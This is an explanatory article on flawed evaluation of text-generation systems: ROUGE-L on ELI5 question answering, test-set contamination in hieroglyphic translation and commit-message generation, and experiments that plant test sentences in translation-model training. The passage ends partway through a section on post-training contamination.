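In the 2021 system, a retriever finds seven Wikipedia paragraphs related to the question, and a generator with 486 million parameters uses them to write an answer. The generator was pretrained on about 28,000 books published before 1919. Krishna and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 272,634 ELI5 examples.

The ranking comes from KILT, a set of tests for systems that look up information. An answer's ROUGE-L score is its best match with any of the available human answers, about 12 per question. For the ranking, that score becomes zero if the top retrieved document isn't one that annotators marked as supporting a human answer. *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering* (Roy, 2021) reports resulting scores of 2.36 for the new system and 1.9 for the previous leader. A system can do well on this measure by retrieving the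 right document and then not using it.

To test whether the system's answers depended on the paragraphs it retrieved, Krishna and colleagues replaced those paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia when the system wrote its answers. ROUGE-L on the validation set fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Even on the roughly 23 per cent of questions for which the retriever had found a document that annotators had marked, ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved paragraphs and 23.91 with random ones.

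ROUGE-L alone could have missed a real difference, so volunteers also compared the answers. They preferred the answer written with relevant paragraphs 40 per cent of the time and the one written with random paragraphs 33 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. For a version of the system with less restricted word choice, they slightly preferred the answers written with random paragraphs, by 37 per cent to 31. So the system was answering mostly from the question alone, as the nearly unchanged ROUGE-L had correctly indicated.

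Krishna and colleagues suggest two reasons. The human answers share few words with the retrieved paragraphs, so fine-tuning did little to train the model to use those paragraphs. Many of the validation questions also closely resembled training questions, which made retrieval less necessary.

### Copied questions and random answers

They also scored texts that were not written to answer the question. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on the validation set. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that combine BART with a retriever.

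| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

A random training answer, which has the forum's style and typical length but is unrelated to the question, still gets two thirds of the best system's score. Copying the question scores well because its words often recur in the answers. On the separate test set, the copied question scored 16.9, below BART + DPR's 17.4 but above RAG's 14.1.

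One validation question is about protecting electronics from an electromagnetic pulse. A random training answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4, higher than the 18.6 for a human answer with practical advice on sealing a metal container.

Volunteers compared the system's answers with the longest human answers. They preferred the human answer 68 per cent of the time and the system's 14 per cent. For factual correctness, the figures were 76 and 2 per cent. They said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually went off topic.

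For example, when explaining why boats are white, the system wrote that many boats have an "airbreathing function", which is useful "if you're a pirate". Near the end it added an "Edit" to say that "the other answers" about visibility were also right, although there were no other answers. The model had learned to match the style in which Reddit users amend their posts.

The human score of 21.2 is a little too low. Krishna and colleagues scored each human answer against the other answers in its thread, so it had one fewer reference to match. They also note that Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them. The best match between any two human answers to the same question averaged 26.2, but this method uses the score itself to choose the answers. Even if these disadvantages explain the whole 3.2-point deficit, the result would be a tie on ROUGE-L, although readers preferred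 the human answer by almost five to one.

### Length and common words

With β = 1, the ROUGE-L formula simplifies to

F1 = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the reference and the answer. Suppose the reference has 130 words. An 18-word answer that copies 18 consecutive words from it gets 36/148, or 0.24. A 130-word answer gets 64/260, or 0.25, if just 32 of its words appear in the same order in the reference. Words such as "the", "is" and "because" can supply many of those matches whatever the subject.

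Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of length by cutting their system's answers short. The full answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4. The first 56 tokens scored 22.2, and the first 18 scored 17.4. Repeating those 18 tokens until they filled the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so most of the benefit of length comes from adding new words.

Length may explain much of the system's lead over BART without a retriever, which scored 20.6 on the test set against the system's 23.2. In a public demonstration on the same task, BART's answers averaged about 59 words. Cutting the new system's answers to about that length lowers its score by 2.2 points, most of the 2.6-point lead. The demonstration used a different version of BART, so the comparison is rough. Still, a fine-tune that taught a model to write full paragraphs instead of single sentences could plausibly gain several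 points of ROUGE-L from that change alone.

Longer answers don't always score higher. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that ROUGE-L fell as answers grew longer on three other sets of questions. The formula may explain the drop, because once an answer covers most of what it can match, further words increase n but add little to the common subsequence. The length that scores best therefore depends on the references, and a fine-tuned model can learn it from them.

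### Many acceptable answers

A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, and two of them may share little beyond common words, so a low score is weak evidence that an answer is bad. Even people answering the same question seldom use the same words, and the best-matching human answers average only 26.2.

Xian and colleagues' results suggest that this matters more than length itself. They had people rate answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. ROUGE-L's correlation with the ratings was 0.56 on factual questions about Wikipedia pages and −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. A good answer to a factual question usually has to contain certain names, dates or terms, and measuring overlap with the reference can detect these. So the ELI5 result doesn't necessarily apply to every task with long answers.

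The X-ray reports are an intermediate case. Their findings are definite, but radiologists can word them in many ways.

### Paraphrased questions in the training set

Fan and colleagues tried to keep similar questions out of the validation and test sets. They used TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones, and held out only questions with no close match. Two questions with the same meaning but different wording can pass this filter.

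Krishna and colleagues looked for such pairs with their retriever, which compares questions by meaning. For each of 300 validation questions, it found the seven most similar training questions. Three crowd workers then judged whether each pair asked approximately the same question, covered similar topics or did neither, and the researchers checked the labels. Of the 300 validation questions, 81 per cent had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic.

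The crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact figure is uncertain. It could be too low as well as too high, because they saw only seven training questions for each validation question.

An automatic classifier trained to recognise duplicate questions from Quora found far less overlap, flagging only 46 per cent of the same 300 questions. It often missed paraphrases that used very different words or sentence structure. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that most of the validation set was clean.

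Despite this much contamination, the system scored about the same on questions it had effectively seen as on the others. When the classifier divided the whole validation set, ROUGE-L was 24.6 on the overlapping questions and 24.2 on the rest. With the human labels, it was 24.3 on the overlapping questions and 24.8 on the rest, though only 53 questions had no paraphrase.

Part of the explanation is that the classifier missed many paraphrased questions. It left 54 per cent of the 300-question sample unflagged. Even if all its flags were right, people had found paraphrases for at least about two thirds of the unflagged questions (35 of the 54 percentage points). The human labels separate the questions better but leave too few without paraphrases for a precise comparison.

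The more important reason is that the training set contained other people's answers to similar questions. If it had contained the references themselves, the model could have memorised them and scored close to 100. The longest answer to the most similar training question scores only 20.7, less than the system's usual 24.4. Recalling such answers perfectly would therefore do little for ROUGE-L, even if it gave the model good content. Copying is much more effective in translation and commit messages, where whole sentences recur.

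The retriever's results support this explanation. For 17.0 per cent of the overlapping questions, its top document was one that annotators had marked, compared with 10.4 per cent of the rest. The overlap clearly helped with finding the right document, which is a task with a definite answer.

The system could also explain how a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electric fields, protects electronics from solar flares. It can't have learned much about modern electronics from books published before 1919, so it probably learned this from ELI5 answers. Similar ROUGE-L scores on overlapping and clean questions are therefore weak evidence that contamination is harmless.

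### What the annotators could judge

Most of the 20 volunteers were computer science students, while the questions covered subjects such as biology, history and politics. They could consult Wikipedia, but told the researchers that experts would be better judges of correctness. They spent about two minutes on each pair of answers and found answers especially hard to judge when one part was right and the rest contradicted or repeated it. Their preference for the human answers is therefore stronger evidence of relevance and coherence than of factual accuracy.

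For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Averaged across fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones 61.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 90 per cent in economics and in law but 24 per cent in history. The samples were small, with one to three experts per field, and the experts often disagreed.

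This GPT-3 model was not fine-tuned on ELI5 and answered from a short prompt. The volunteers' strong preference for human answers in 2021 therefore reflects that system's weaknesses more than any general superiority of Reddit users.

Xu and colleagues also reanalysed the 2021 comparisons between human and generated answers, leaving out ties. People had preferred the human answer in 81 per cent of the 419 pairs. ROUGE gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 43 per cent of them, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Always picking the longer answer would have matched people's choices 61 per cent of the time.

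### Random pairings in RECOM

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, found a better way to measure how much of an overlap score is unrelated to the question. They collected questions posted in September 2025 on r/AskReddit, a forum where people mostly ask for opinions and experiences. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered 11,528 of them in under 50 words. All five had finished training before the questions were posted, which rules out contamination.

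The references were the direct replies to each question, and an answer's score was its best match with any of them. The researchers then paired each question with the same model's answer to a different question and scored the answers again. Both sets contain exactly the same answers, so they have the same lengths and style and differ only in whether each answer was written for the question it is paired with.

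| Model | Average words | BLEU-1, real / random | ROUGE-L, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 22.1 / 16 | 21.1 / 12 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 22.6 / 16 | 21.8 / 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 21.7 / 17 | 18.1 / 12 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 21.1 / 17 | 16.7 / 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 22.0 / 18 | 17.4 / 12 |

Every model scored higher with the right questions than with the wrong ones. But with the wrong questions, the models kept about three quarters of their BLEU-1 score, which measures single-word overlap, and well over half of their ROUGE-L score.

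The models were much harder to tell apart. Their BLEU-1 scores span only 1.5 points, which is small compared with the variation between questions. ROUGE-L separates them a little more, but the two models with the shortest answers score highest. The replies average only 19 words, so the same length effect as before probably now favours short answers.

Three AI judges also recognised relevant answers easily but had difficulty ranking the models. They tended to give higher relevance ratings to the models that wrote longer answers, while ROUGE-L tended to score those models lower.

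The five models may be similar in quality. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings to check this, so RECOM can't show that overlap scores would miss a large difference between models.

Krishna and colleagues overgeneralized in 2021 when they wrote that ROUGE-L cannot distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. Over thousands of questions, it can distinguish a model's relevant answers from its irrelevant ones. Their criticism still applies to comparisons between systems whose answers differ in length and style, as a model's answers usually do before and after a narrow fine-tune.

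The same pairing could help separate the sources of a gain from fine-tuning. Suppose a model's ROUGE-L rises from 15 to 25, while the score of its randomly paired answers rises from 10 to 19. About nine of the ten points then come from length and phrasing that suit any question, and about one from a closer match with the question asked.

*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows how misleading a score can be without this comparison. The models' answers had less than 8 per cent BLEU-1 overlap with the references but more than 99 per cent similarity on a measure that compares numerical representations of whole texts. The researchers concluded that the models had preserved the meaning in different words. They had no random pairings, so they couldn't know whether unrelated answers would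 also have scored close to 99 per cent. In RECOM, real answers scored 85 to 87 per cent on BERTScore, another measure of similarity in meaning, and random ones scored 84.

The references also changed between the two papers. The earlier paper used a single AI-written summary of each thread as the reference, and Llama-3.1-8B had a BLEU-1 of 7.6. The later paper used the actual replies, and the model scored 22.0 with the same prompt, so a model's overlap score can nearly triple without fine-tuning.

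## Repeated sentences in hieroglyphic translation and commit messages

The Reddit system gained little from paraphrased questions in its training set, because people who answer the same question rarely use the same words. Repetition matters more when one sentence is the right output for many different inputs. Ancient Egyptian medical texts contain many such sentences, because their recipes repeat instructions to cook, grind or drink something.

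In 2024 Mattia De Cao and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 61.5 out of 100 for translating hieroglyphs into German. They had fine-tuned M2M-100, a general translation model, on texts from the Thesaurus Linguae Aegyptiae, the largest digital collection of Egyptian texts with translations. When Toutou, Harb and Basta tested the publicly released model for *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), it scored only 37.0. Looking for the reason, they found that 16 of the 50 test translations also appeared in the training set.

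### How translations ended up in both sets

The training set has 18,669 usable pairs of hieroglyphic text and German translation. Its creators removed duplicates by comparing only the hieroglyphs, so they missed pairs in which different signs had the same German translation. They also split the collection sentence by sentence. As a result, all 33 documents in the test set also supplied training sentences. One of these documents supplied 804 training sentences and five test sentences.

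Toutou and colleagues ignored capitals, punctuation and editorial brackets when they compared the translations. Thirteen of the 16 repeated translations are short medical instructions, such as "Werde fein zermahlen" ("be finely ground"). If a test sentence counts as repeated when at least 70 per cent of its eight-character sequences occur in the training translations, the number rises from 16 to 25.

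The researchers tested the released model, a copy they retrained with the original settings, and three models they fine-tuned with newer methods. The last was mBART-50, a different translation model.

| Model | BLEU, all 50 | BLEU, 16 repeated | BLEU, other 34 | COMET, 16 repeated | COMET, other 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 37.0 | 60.3 | 30.9 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| Retrained, original settings | 42.2 | 77.5 | 33.8 | 0.871 | 0.650 |
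| M2M-100, newer methods | 46.8 | 83.8 | 37.3 | 0.924 | 0.660 |
| The same, lower learning rate | 47.3 | 77.9 | 39.2 | 0.915 | 0.676 |
| mBART-50, newer methods | 41.9 | 72.8 | 33.7 | 0.905 | 0.651 |

Every model scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on the repeated translations. Scores on COMET, a learned metric of translation quality, were also higher, which suggests that these translations really were better. But COMET scores don't show whether a model memorised a correct translation or worked it out, so switching to a learned metric does not solve the problem of contamination.

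The repeated sentences raised the score for the whole test set by only 6 to 10 points. They average 4.1 words, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they supply only about a quarter of the words in BLEU's pooled counts.

Repetition therefore can't account for the original 61.5. Toutou and colleagues estimate the plausible inflation at 22 to 31 points, but they calculated this by subtracting their own models' scores on the other 34 sentences from 61.5. In a simulation that mixed one model's results in different proportions, a test set with 32 per cent repeated sentences scored 46.5, and one with 50 per cent scored 52.0. A score of 61.5 would require roughly 70 per cent repeated sentences.

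The original result may have come from a different test set or a different version of the model, and the researchers had access to neither. De Cao (2024) calls the released model "the model of the article" on its download page, *hiero transformer*, without naming the version.

### Removing whole documents

Keeping each document entirely in either the training set or the test set can reduce contamination. To test this, Toutou and colleagues removed from the training set every sentence that came from the 33 test documents, which made up 28 per cent of the training pairs, and trained one of their models further on the rest. Its BLEU score on the repeated translations fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. On the 25 test sentences with the least overlap, its score rose from 39.6 to 40.3.

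The researchers attribute the small drop to eight of the 16 translations also appearing in other documents and so remaining in the training set. "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked") occurs 87 times in the training data, across many papyri. They therefore recommend splitting the data by document, then removing or limiting repeated translations, and then checking that no test translation remains in the training set.

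A second possible explanation is that the model may have retained the eight removed translations from earlier training. The researchers continued from a model that had already trained on all the sentences, rather than starting again from the original M2M-100. They also used a low learning rate and chose the version saved after 300 steps. To test this explanation, they could fine-tune a fresh copy of M2M-100 on the reduced training set and score the eight removed translations separately from the eight that remained.

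### Two retrieval baselines

Toutou and colleagues built two retrieval baselines, which copy an existing training answer instead of generating one. One of them finds the training translation that best matches the correct test translation and copies it. It scored 81.8 on the 16 repeated sentences, about as high as the best models. It couldn't be used as a translator, because it needs the correct translation first. Its score shows that copying from the training set would be enough to match the best models here, but not that those models copied.

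The other baseline sees only the hieroglyphs. It finds the training text with the most similar hieroglyphs and copies that text's translation, scoring 22.0 on the same sentences. The researchers write that the 59.8-point gap between the baselines directly measures the contribution of memorisation, but I think it measures how much easier it is to copy the right sentence if you already know the answer.

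The second baseline is a more useful comparison for the fine-tuned models, which also saw only the hieroglyphs and scored 60 to 84. The models were much better at choosing the right formula than a simple search. They may have learned to read the signs, but a poor measure of similarity could also explain the baseline's low score.

### Memorised or translated

A model that has memorised "be finely ground" still has to recognise when to write it. The training set contains 15,842 different German translations, so a model that ignored the hieroglyphs would seldom pick the right one. A competent human translator also renders a stock formula the same way each time. We would expect high scores on repeated formulas both from a model that has learned to read them and from one that has linked particular strings of signs to particular German sentences.

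Toutou and colleagues argue that the models memorised translations independently of the hieroglyphs. For 10 of the 16 repeated sentences, at least one training example has the same German translation but almost entirely different signs. But a formula can occur dozens of times in the training set, and one dissimilar example doesn't rule out many similar ones. On average, hieroglyphs in the repeated sentences overlapped more with those in the training set (0.883) than hieroglyphs in the other sentences did (0.543). The models may therefore have recognised familiar signs.

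The best evidence for their view is only one sentence, "Werde fein zerrieben" ("be finely crushed"), whose hieroglyphs don't overlap with any training example. A model that translated it correctly was probably guessing a common formula.

They also point to translation into English, where only one of the 50 test translations is repeated and the models scored just 11.5 to 18.8. A shortage of English training data could explain the low scores. Fewer than 6,000 of the 61,330 examples in the full training set lack a German translation, so the models probably had far less English than German to learn from.

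The two groups of German test sentences differ in difficulty as well as repetition. The repeated ones are shorter and mostly follow a simple pattern, while the others include religious and literary texts. The models made serious errors on those, such as turning "hundreds sacrifice to him" into "he counts to 100" and replacing a goddess's name with a word for escape. "Be cooked" might be easier for a model to translate than a hymn, even if the model had never seen the phrase before.

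The groups are also very small. For the released model, the 95 per cent interval runs from 37.9 to 88.0 on the repeated sentences and from 16.2 to 43.6 on the others. These intervals overlap, although the paper states that no model's do. The two intervals don't overlap for the other four models, so the difference in scores is probably real, even if its cause is uncertain.

A better test would compare the same 16 sentences with and without exposure, as in experiments that deliberately add test data to training. The researchers could remove every training example that has one of the 16 translations and fine-tune M2M-100 again from the start. If the new model still scored around 80 on those sentences, it could translate them without having memorised the German. If it scored around 35, most of the original model's advantage came from having seen them.

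Whether the repeated sentences belong in the test set depends on how someone will use the translator. An Egyptologist working through another medical papyrus will meet many of the same formulas, and getting them right saves time. The score on all 50 sentences may reasonably predict how well the translator will do that work. For sentences nobody has translated before, that score is misleading, and the 31 to 39 BLEU on the other 34 sentences is the better estimate. Toutou and colleagues consider that level good enough to sort through texts if an expert checks the translations.

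### Commit messages written by programs

Commit messages repeat partly because programs write some of them. In 2017 Jiang and colleagues trained a translation model to turn a diff, which lists the lines a code change adds and removes, into a one-sentence message. They trained it from scratch on commits from popular Java projects rather than fine-tuning it, but the corpus was narrow and the test set came from the same source. The model scored 31.92 BLEU.

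Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, examined the messages behind that score. About 13 per cent of the test messages came from a single automatic tool, which wrote "ignore update" followed by a file name. Another 3 per cent were trivial messages such as "update changelog", which add no information to the list of changed files, and a short script could write both kinds.

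When Liu and colleagues removed these messages from the training and test sets and retrained the model, its BLEU score fell to 14.19. The table shows how its precision changed and the results of a copying system they built for comparison.

| Data and system | BLEU | 1-gram | 2-gram | 3-gram | 4-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, trained model | 31.92 | 38.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Original data, copying | 38.55 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
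| Cleaned data, trained model | 14.19 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Cleaned data, copying | 16.42 | 27.6 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Precision usually drops steeply as n-grams get longer, but on the original data it hardly falls after 2-grams and rises slightly from 3-grams to 4-grams. The automatic messages probably caused this, because their file paths made them long and the model reproduced them almost perfectly. Precisions this flat are a reason to check the test set for repeated text.

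Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model's smaller training set could explain part of the drop, but a later experiment by Tao and colleagues makes that unlikely. In that experiment, the original model scored 97 BLEU on the automatic and trivial messages alone. On the remaining test messages, training without the automatic and trivial ones raised smoothed BLEU from 19.1 to 21.6. So removing easy items from the test set lowered the overall score, even though the model itself had improved slightly.

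### Copying the nearest neighbour

Liu and colleagues also had two people rate 200 of the original model's messages. The raters judged 71 to be good, and for 70 of these the researchers found a nearly identical training message attached to a similar code change. For example, the model wrote "Add h2o_hosts" for a change that imported a component of that name, and a training message for a similar change read "add h2o_hosts".

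This sounds like proof of copying, but there is no matching count for the bad messages. Most test changes closely resembled some training change, so many of the bad messages may have had close matches too. The copying system provides stronger evidence. For each new code change, it works as follows:

1. It counts the words in the change and finds the five training changes with the most similar counts.
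2. It calculates the BLEU score between the new change and each of those five, which takes word order into account.
3. It outputs the message attached to the training change with the highest score.

This system needs no training and processed the test set in 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained their model for 38 hours. The untrained system still had the higher BLEU score on both the original and the cleaned data.

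Human raters found only a small difference between the two systems. Six doctoral students scored the systems' messages from 0 to 4 against the references for 200 changes from the cleaned data. The copying system averaged 1.46 and the trained model 1.34. The share of messages that earned a 3 or 4 was 27.8 per cent for the copying system and 27.4 per cent for the trained model. Most messages from both systems earned a 0 or 1.

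The trained model got the higher rating for 30 of the 200 changes. In 20 of those cases both messages were poor, but the model's at least began with the right verb. In nine others its message matched one in the training set, so it had apparently found a better one to reuse. The remaining message, "Prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.9", was not in the training set. The model had learned a pattern and filled in a new version number, but the correct number was 1.3.8.

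The comparison is fair because the copying system had access only to the data available to the trained model. In the hieroglyphic audit, a similar copying baseline scored far below the fine-tuned models, even on repeated sentences. The commit-message model could not match its copying baseline, which is much better evidence that it had learned little beyond reusing messages.

Copying works less well when exact repeats are rare. Tao and colleagues found that even in the cleaned data, 16 per cent of the test messages also appeared in the training set. On that data, the copying system scored 23.1 on smoothed BLEU, and PtrGNCMsg, a neural model, scored 19.0. On another collection, whose creators had removed duplicates, the copying system scored 9.1 and PtrGNCMsg 12.7. The two collections also differ in size and in the kinds of changes they include, so duplicates may not explain the whole reversal.

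### Splitting by time or by project

Tao and colleagues also showed that the best system depends on how researchers split the data. They collected 450,000 commits in each of five programming languages and split them three ways. The table shows the average smoothed BLEU scores. CommitGen is Jiang and colleagues' model.

| System | Random split | Later commits in test set | New projects in test set |
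|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour copying | 17.82 | 9.86 | 5.97 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 | 12.98 | 8.61 |
| NMT | 14.18 | 8.41 | 6.46 |
| CommitGen | 14.12 | 6.82 | 5.83 |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 | 11.17 | 7.76 |

Copying training messages ranks first with a random split, but third on later commits and fourth on new projects. PtrGNCMsg and CoDiSum do best on both of these harder tests. Both can copy words from the new code change, which probably helps them name functions and files that no training message mentions.

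A random split suits a system that will fill in missing messages in a project's existing history. For a tool that suggests messages as programmers work, the test set should contain only commits made after those in the training set, because the tool won't have future commits to train on when it is used. A test on new projects estimates how the tool would perform for a team whose code was not in its training data.

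The low scores on new projects may not mean the messages are wrong, because each project has its own names and phrasing. In a further test on single projects, the NMT model averaged 3.57 after training only on other projects and 14.45 after training only on the project itself. Overlap scores can't show how much of that difference comes from understanding the project's code and how much from learning its style.

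How data is split into training and test sets also affects evaluations that don't compare text. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that predict which lines of code developers will remove soonest. The measure is concordance, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split lines by file, about 0.75 when they split them by commit, and 0.72 when they tested on later data. One commit often adds lines to several files, and those lines tend to last for similar lengths of time. Splitting by file can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

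### Stock phrases without exact repeats

Learning common phrases is still an advantage after duplicates are removed. In *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (2023), Dong, Lou and colleagues studied five neural systems on a collection without duplicate code changes. Between 86 and 90 per cent of the systems' messages followed one of a few simple patterns, such as "Add …", "Fix …" or "Remove unused …", compared with 47 per cent of the human messages.

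Dong and colleagues then hid the code by replacing every word with the mark at the start of its line, which is a plus sign for added lines, a minus sign for removed lines and a blank for unchanged ones. The input still showed how much code had changed and where, but not its content. After retraining on these marks, the best system scored 15.42 BLEU, compared with 17.48 with the original code.

The system kept 88 per cent of its BLEU score without seeing any code. The marks are useful, since a change that only adds lines often deserves a message beginning with "Add", but they don't show what the programmer added or why. Most of the score therefore came from guessing the type of change and completing a common phrase, which is style matching with very little understanding of the code.

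### Prompted models and newer commits

More recent language models can write commit messages from a prompt, without fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 16 examples of similar code changes with their messages. The model scored 18.04 BLEU on a filtered version of Tao and colleagues' collection. Copying the message from the most similar code change scored 17.98, and COME, which combines a fine-tuned model with retrieval, scored 25.07.

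On BLEU, GPT-3.5-Turbo looked no better than copying and much worse than COME. Three people also rated messages for 100 changes without knowing which system had written each message. Half the changes came from this collection and half from newer data. The raters gave the best prompted models significantly higher ratings than the best of the older systems.

In a smaller test, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 13.40 BLEU with 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt and 19.26 with 16 similar ones. Similar examples may help the model understand the code change, but they also contain the project's usual phrases and sometimes the reference message itself.

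Wu and colleagues also collected commits from 2022 or later, to avoid contamination from GPT-3.5-Turbo's general training. On newer commits from the same projects, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 32.99 and COME scored 28.63. Wu and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but the comparison may favour GPT-3.5-Turbo. COME had trained only on the older collection, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's examples appear to have come from the training part of a random split of the newer commits, so they could include messages from the same projects and period as the test commits.

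The copying system's results support this concern. Its score rose from 17.98 on the older commits to 26.90 on the newer ones, which suggests that many of the newer ones had close matches among the available examples. In a third test, on projects in five other programming languages, the researchers retrained COME on the new data, and it scored 34.22 to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 32.63.

Researchers still use nearest-neighbour copying as a baseline, for example in *CAMGen* (2026), which gives every system the same test changes and references. *CommitSuite* (2026) proposes judging messages without references, because programmers' messages vary so much in quality. A system then can't gain points by reproducing "update changelog", as long as the judge checks whether the message explains the change.

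## Translation models trained on their own test sentences

In the hieroglyphic test set, the repeated sentences were also shorter and simpler than the others, so they may have scored higher because the model had seen them in training or because they were easier to translate. To separate these explanations, Kocyigit and colleagues deliberately added test sentences to the training data of some models but not others, then compared the models' scores on the same test set.

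One study planted test sentences during general training. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had seen its test sentences during fine-tuning, then deliberately trained a second model on test sentences. The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model gains from seeing only the reference translations.

### One clean model and its contaminated branches

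Kocyigit and colleagues assembled 325 billion tokens of training text, of which 60 per cent was English, 35 per cent other languages and 5 per cent sentences paired with translations. Their main test set came from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. About a tenth of their test items already overlapped heavily with the training text, so they deleted those items. The items whose source and translation both overlapped were mostly ordinary sentences, such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy."

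They then trained two clean baseline models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training every contaminated version from scratch would have cost too much, so they used branching:

1. They loaded a checkpoint, a copy of the baseline saved partway through its training.
2. They continued training with the same settings and data, but replaced less than 5 per cent of the examples in each affected batch with test items.
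3. They trained the branch to the same end point as the baseline and compared the two.

Branching cut total training compute by more than half. It also made the comparison fairer, because the planted items were almost the only difference between a branch and its baseline.

The researchers tested 42 conditions at each model size. Some models were trained on only the source sentences, some on only the target sentences (the reference translations), and others on both, laid out exactly as in the test, with the name of the language before each sentence. The researchers inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of each item, either after 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the training or at random points between 30 and 90 per cent.

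The table shows BLEU scores for English to German on the 2023 test, with the items planted at the 90 per cent point.

| Model | Planted text | No copies | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Source only | 30.95 | 31.95 | 31.57 | 31.09 |
| 8B | Target only | 30.95 | 32.11 | 33.09 | 33.13 |
| 8B | Both | 30.95 | 34.34 | 40.64 | 47.55 |
| 1B | Both | 21.71 | 23.37 | 25.60 | 28.70 |

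Training on ten copies of the paired test sentences raised the 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 30.95 to 40.64. Across all languages and conditions, the inflation reached about 30 points for this model and about 9 for the smaller one. With paired sentences, the larger model's inflation was 2.5 times the smaller model's on average. Training on source or target sentences alone had small effects, raising scores for some language pairs and lowering them for others.

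### The untouched 2024 test

To check for real improvement, Kocyigit and colleagues used sentences from the 2024 competition, which they had not planted. These are the gains over the baseline for English to German when the models saw both sides:

| Copies | 8B, 2023 test | 8B, 2024 test | 1B, 2023 test | 1B, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39 | 1.12 | 1.66 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 9.69 | 1.86 | 3.89 | 1.25 |
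| 100 | 16.60 | 2.13 | 6.99 | 1.80 |

The models improved a little on new sentences, but with ten copies, only about a fifth of the larger model's gain carried over to the 2024 test. Increasing the copies from 10 to 100 added almost 7 points on the planted sentences and 0.3 on the new ones. Across the language pairs tested in both years, the average gain was up to 26 points larger on the 2023 test than on the 2024 one.

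The two tests differ in difficulty, and the researchers acknowledge that a BLEU point doesn't represent the same improvement at every score level. They also trained only one model per condition, and scores for individual language pairs fluctuated between checkpoints, so the one-copy results are uncertain. But neither problem could plausibly explain a 26-point gap.

Scores on a learned metric were also inflated, as with the hieroglyphic translations. When the training data included ten copies of the test sentences and their translations, the larger model's English-to-German score on MetricX, where lower is better, improved from 3.64 to 2.38 on the 2023 test.

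### Model size, copies and timing

Other experiments also found that larger models gain more from the same exposure. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice questions four times each into 7 billion tokens of training text. A model with 124 million parameters did 5 percentage points better on those questions than on held-out ones, and a model with 1.6 billion did 20 points better. A developer comparing fine-tuned models of different sizes on a contaminated test set could mistake a larger model's better memory of the test items for better learning.

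A model also needs some knowledge of the language to benefit from contamination. Kocyigit and colleagues planted translations into English from Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had deliberately left out of the rest of the training text. Even after 100 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model scored below 2 BLEU on all three. Among the languages the models knew, contamination raised scores more for translation out of English than into English, although scores out of English had started lower.

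The inflation fades if training continues on other text. When the larger model trained on 100 copies of the German-to-English items early on, its score jumped to about 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Late exposure produced a smaller jump but left a higher final score. Spreading the copies throughout training left the most inflation, and is probably closest to how test sentences get into web text by accident.

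Bordt and colleagues measured this forgetting in a model with 7 billion parameters. Training it on test questions four times raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. After it trained on clean text for 13 per cent of its remaining training schedule, 87 per cent of that gain was gone.

Kocyigit and colleagues therefore suspect that experiments which deliberately add test items during fine-tuning exaggerate the effect of contamination in general training. This is a good reason not to apply their results to general training. But when a fine-tuning set contains test items, the model may have little or no later training in which to forget them, so the larger effect may be the relevant one for judging a narrow fine-tune.

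### Leaks that return after clean fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also bring back test items from general training that a model seems to have forgotten. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra training, with five copies of maths and programming test items planted near the start. By the end, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups further on the tasks' official training sets, which contain none of the test items.

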